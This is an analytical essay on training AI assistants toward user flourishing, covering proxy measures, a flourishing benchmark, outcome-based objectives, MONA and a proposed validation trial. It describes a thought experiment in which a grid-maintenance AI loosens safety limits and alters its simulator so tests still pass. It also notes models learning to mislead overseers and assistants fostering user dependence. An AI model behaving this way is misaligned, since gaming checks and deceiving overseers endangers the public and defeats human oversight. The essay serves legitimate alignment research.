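In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They favor long studies of users, but because such data is hard to collect at scale, they also want short-term measures that predict flourishing. They mainly suggest measuring immediate shifts in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with other people). Self-determination theory, an established psychological theory, treats these as basic human needs.

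They cite the theory but report no data showing that a shift after a session predicts how well someone is doing a year later, across individuals or across trials.

The shifts may not predict this. Denton and colleagues list greater confidence and perceived autonomy among the immediate benefits of AI, and loss of self-trust and agency among its long-term risks. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic model felt better understood by it but were less satisfied with their dealings with other people. On a relatedness question that did not specify "other people", their answers might have looked like a success.

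Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest *scaffolded success*, where the assistant helps a user finish a task while building the user's skill to do it alone. This is more promising because a company can test the skill by taking the assistant away. Such a test would have revealed the harm to the Turkish students who practised with ordinary GPT-4, whereas asking them how competent they felt might not have.

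Another approach is to have an AI model judge whether a reply would help someone flourish. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,229 questions on seven areas of life, including health, relationships, finances and faith. About 69% of the questions have a correct answer. For the rest, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?", a judge model acts as an expert and checks the reply against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the advice is actionable. Judges also score replies for their bearing on other areas of life. A model's score in each area is the geometric mean of its scores on these three parts (the cube root of their product), so a low score on one part lowers the score for the whole area.

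In health, OpenAI's o3 ranked highest of the 28 models tested, and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, ranked lowest.

| Model | Questions with correct answers | Judged replies to health questions | Judged on health in other replies | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78 | 92 | 80 | 83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23 | 88 | 76 | 54 |

The judges gave the two models similar scores, and most of the gap between the models comes from exam questions on anatomy, medicine and nutrition. The pattern is similar across all seven areas. On each area's own questions, o3's judged replies averaged 74 and the small model's averaged 68, while on the factual questions o3 averaged 79 and the small model 25. The small model may give advice almost as good as o3's. The judges may also be rewarding a warm, practical tone that even a weak model can produce.

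Hilliard and colleagues planned to compare their judges with human experts but had not yet done so. They note that the benchmark covers only single replies, and that finding out whether the advice helps people flourish would take a longitudinal study. Agreement with human judges would not be conclusive either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that if people have no settled view on a question and make up an answer, reproducing their answers does not show that a model can judge anything. A benchmark of this kind may be useful for finding bad advice, but it is a poor training target until someone has checked it against what happens to users.

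In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose a "return on flourishing", which compares how much a system improves people's lives with what it costs. They add safeguards so that a gain in one area cannot hide a serious loss in another. They state that they have not calibrated the weights or run a field trial, and that the measure is not ready to serve as an AI's reward.

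### Keeping objectives short

Some researchers worry more about what a capable AI might do to achieve an outcome than about how noisy the outcome is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes objectives that score outcomes from objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating what people do. Rewarding outcomes is attractive because a designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. But this leaves the AI free to use methods the designer would never have allowed.

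In one thought experiment, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so the software still passes. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

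Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much information a designer must supply to make a fixed outcome-based objective safe for a highly capable AI. In simplified notation,

bits needed ≥ D(v, q) / p

where v is the lowest acceptable value, and q is slightly above the average value that results if the AI optimizes an objective unrelated to what people want. D(v, q) measures how far apart these two values are. The chance that the AI could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the situations it might face, is at most p. A small p raises the requirement because the designer must describe many acceptable outcomes in case most of them turn out to be unattainable.

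With v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the limit is 2.3 million bits, roughly the text of a short novel, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be too large to supply, since a full description of one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of these descriptions. But the formula includes only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which is far less than a full description if safe outcomes are fairly common.

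The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that grouping hardly helps if similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same situations. The result is a reason for caution with very capable systems, but it doesn't establish that training an assistant on life satisfaction would be catastrophic.

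It is also not an argument for session ratings, which score an outcome too. The number of grid outages is itself a quick measure. Marklund and colleagues recommend limiting how capable the AI is or how hard it optimizes, and they prove that some proxy can do good if the limit is strict enough. They also suggest continually updating the objective as people see what the AI does, but their theorem does not cover this.

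*MONA* proposes a different kind of limit, which is to reward each step based on an overseer's forecast instead of later results. The overseer can take as long as necessary, and could even run a prediction market or a research project before giving a score. But the model can still learn to mislead the overseer, and it may miss good actions that the overseer mistakes for bad ones, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. The paper, from January 2025, recommends against using the method on the AI systems of that time, arguing that their risks were too limited to justify the loss of performance.

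### Measuring far ahead and planning far ahead

Much of the disagreement between these positions disappears once we separate two horizons. The *measuring horizon* is how far into the future the developer looks when judging a reply. The *planning horizon* is how far into the future training gives the model credit for the effects of its reply. A developer can lengthen either without lengthening the other.

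| | Short planning horizon | Long planning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Short measuring horizon | The user rates a session, and only that session earns the credit | The model earns the total of a user's session ratings over a year |
| Long measuring horizon | An overseer forecasts how a reply will affect the user's loneliness in six months | The model earns credit for the user's actual loneliness six months later |

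The top right cell may be the worst of the four. It rewards a model for making users dependent if dependent users give more or better ratings, without measuring whether they are lonely. Denton and colleagues object to the short measuring horizon in the top row, while *MONA* objects to the long planning horizon in the right-hand column. Both could accept a forecast if it has been shown to be accurate.

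Anderson and colleagues' follow-ups fit in the bottom right if the company uses each user's answer to reward the conversation that led to it. *MONA* rules this out because approval must not depend on the observed results of the model's actions. When approval did depend on them in the paper's experiments, the model could again learn multi-step tricks.

A company could compromise by training a forecaster on follow-ups from past conversations, then freezing the forecaster while training the assistant. But the forecaster will eventually need newer data. Suppose the assistant has begun to talk users out of their ambitions, and those users report being more satisfied a month later. A forecaster retrained on their answers would score such conversations highly, and the next round of training would make them more common. Repeated retraining would then produce the same behavior as a long planning horizon,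 even though the assistant never planned it.

Long-term outcomes are safer to use in evaluation than in training. The company can compare a few finished versions in a confirmatory trial and keep the results out of the reward. Choosing between versions still optimizes for the measured outcome, but picking the best of three applies far less optimization pressure than training does.

### Who chooses the distal goal

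A company that trains its AI for user satisfaction can at least say it gives people what they want. If it trains for well-being instead, it has to decide what well-being is, and people may reasonably disagree. For example, someone who moves to a remote cabin to write a novel may accept a lonely year, but an assistant trained to reduce loneliness would keep suggesting that they call a friend.

Whether a benchmark counts something as a part of flourishing or as a path to it affects the results. Tyler VanderWeele, whose research on flourishing Hilliard and colleagues build on, treats religious community as a path to flourishing, not a part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a separate area, and o3 scored 43 on it. Without that area, o3's overall score would be 78 instead of 72.

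Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode and can leave it, and that the assistant explains any disagreement by referring to the user's own goals and the evidence. They concede that default settings and labels can still steer people. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish guidance a person has authorized from goals someone else imposes. They would like many communities to shape their own assistants, in contrast to China, where the law requires generative AI to follow values set by the Communist Party. They leave open what an assistant should do when its view of someone's long-term good conflicts with what that person wants.

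A company could also ask the public what principles its AI should follow. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 people draft principles for a model. The resulting model was less biased on several social dimensions and did as well on standard tests. Public input makes the choice of principles more legitimate, but it doesn't show that following them improves anyone's life.

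Perhaps the least paternalistic option is to let each user name a goal and later ask them about progress or regret. But scores for different goals are hard to compare, and an assistant could steer users toward easy goals. A deeper problem, according to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), is that some decisions concern a future nobody can know, and an AI that presents one path as the best may close off others too early. The paper therefore proposes that evaluators ask whether a system helps people think about their aims, seek support from others and change course. An assistant could do well on this test even if a user's choice turned out badly.

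### A validation study for relatedness

Relatedness is a good proposed stand-in to test because it should be closely tied to loneliness. Suppose the company with the AI assistant wants to train on it. After each session, the company asks users how connected they feel to the people in their lives. The question has to mention people, or users may answer about the assistant. Six months later, an outside research team sends a standard loneliness questionnaire to everyone who started using the assistant, including those who have stopped.

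The company should recruit people who are willing to use a well-being mode and randomly assign them to versions. If it compared people who chose the mode with people who did not, the first group might improve simply because they were more eager to change. As before, each comparison needs 6,300 people per arm.

| Comparisons | People who finish | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 20 between ordinary versions | 252,000 | To estimate how well effects on relatedness predict effects on loneliness |
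| 4 between a version trained on relatedness and the version it started from | 50,400 | To see whether the prediction survives training |
| 1 between the starting version and no assistant | 12,600 | To see whether the starting version already makes people lonelier |

The trial would need 315,000 people to finish it, or about 470,000 recruits if a third drop out. The company would also need records of time spent with the assistant and with friends to investigate a failure. Some versions may do harm, so the outside team should check for harm during the trial and be able to stop any version early.

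The four trained versions are what most existing validation studies lack. They should range from light to very heavy training on relatedness, since a measure may hold up at first and fail later. Suppose the ordinary versions show that each gain of 1 standard deviation in relatedness goes with a fall of 0.25 in loneliness. The trained versions might then give these results, in standard deviations:

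| Training on relatedness | Gain in relatedness | Predicted fall in loneliness | Measured fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.02 (−0.015 to 0.055) |
| Moderate | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 (0.015 to 0.085) |
| Heavy | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 (−0.005 to 0.065) |
| Very heavy | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.06 (−0.095 to −0.025) |

The company should write down in advance which result would disqualify relatedness as a training target. A sensible rule is to reject it if any trained version raises relatedness but makes users lonelier, with the whole interval for the change in loneliness on the harmful side. The version in the last row meets that condition. But even if training had no effect on loneliness, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of the four intervals fell entirely on the harmful side, so the company should repeat a failed comparison before abandoning the measure.

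After a confirmed failure, the company could still use relatedness to compare ordinary versions, for which the prediction held. Continuing to train on relatedness and stopping at the moderate level would be risky, because a more capable model could reach the harmful range with less training, and the company could not predict from the study where that range would begin.

If no trained version did harm but the ordinary versions showed no clear relationship, relatedness would be unproven. The company would have no good reason to train on it, though it could run more comparisons. If relatedness passed, the company could repeat just the four comparisons with trained versions whenever it substantially changed its training method, instead of repeating the whole study for every new model. Each repeat would take about 50,000 people and another six months.
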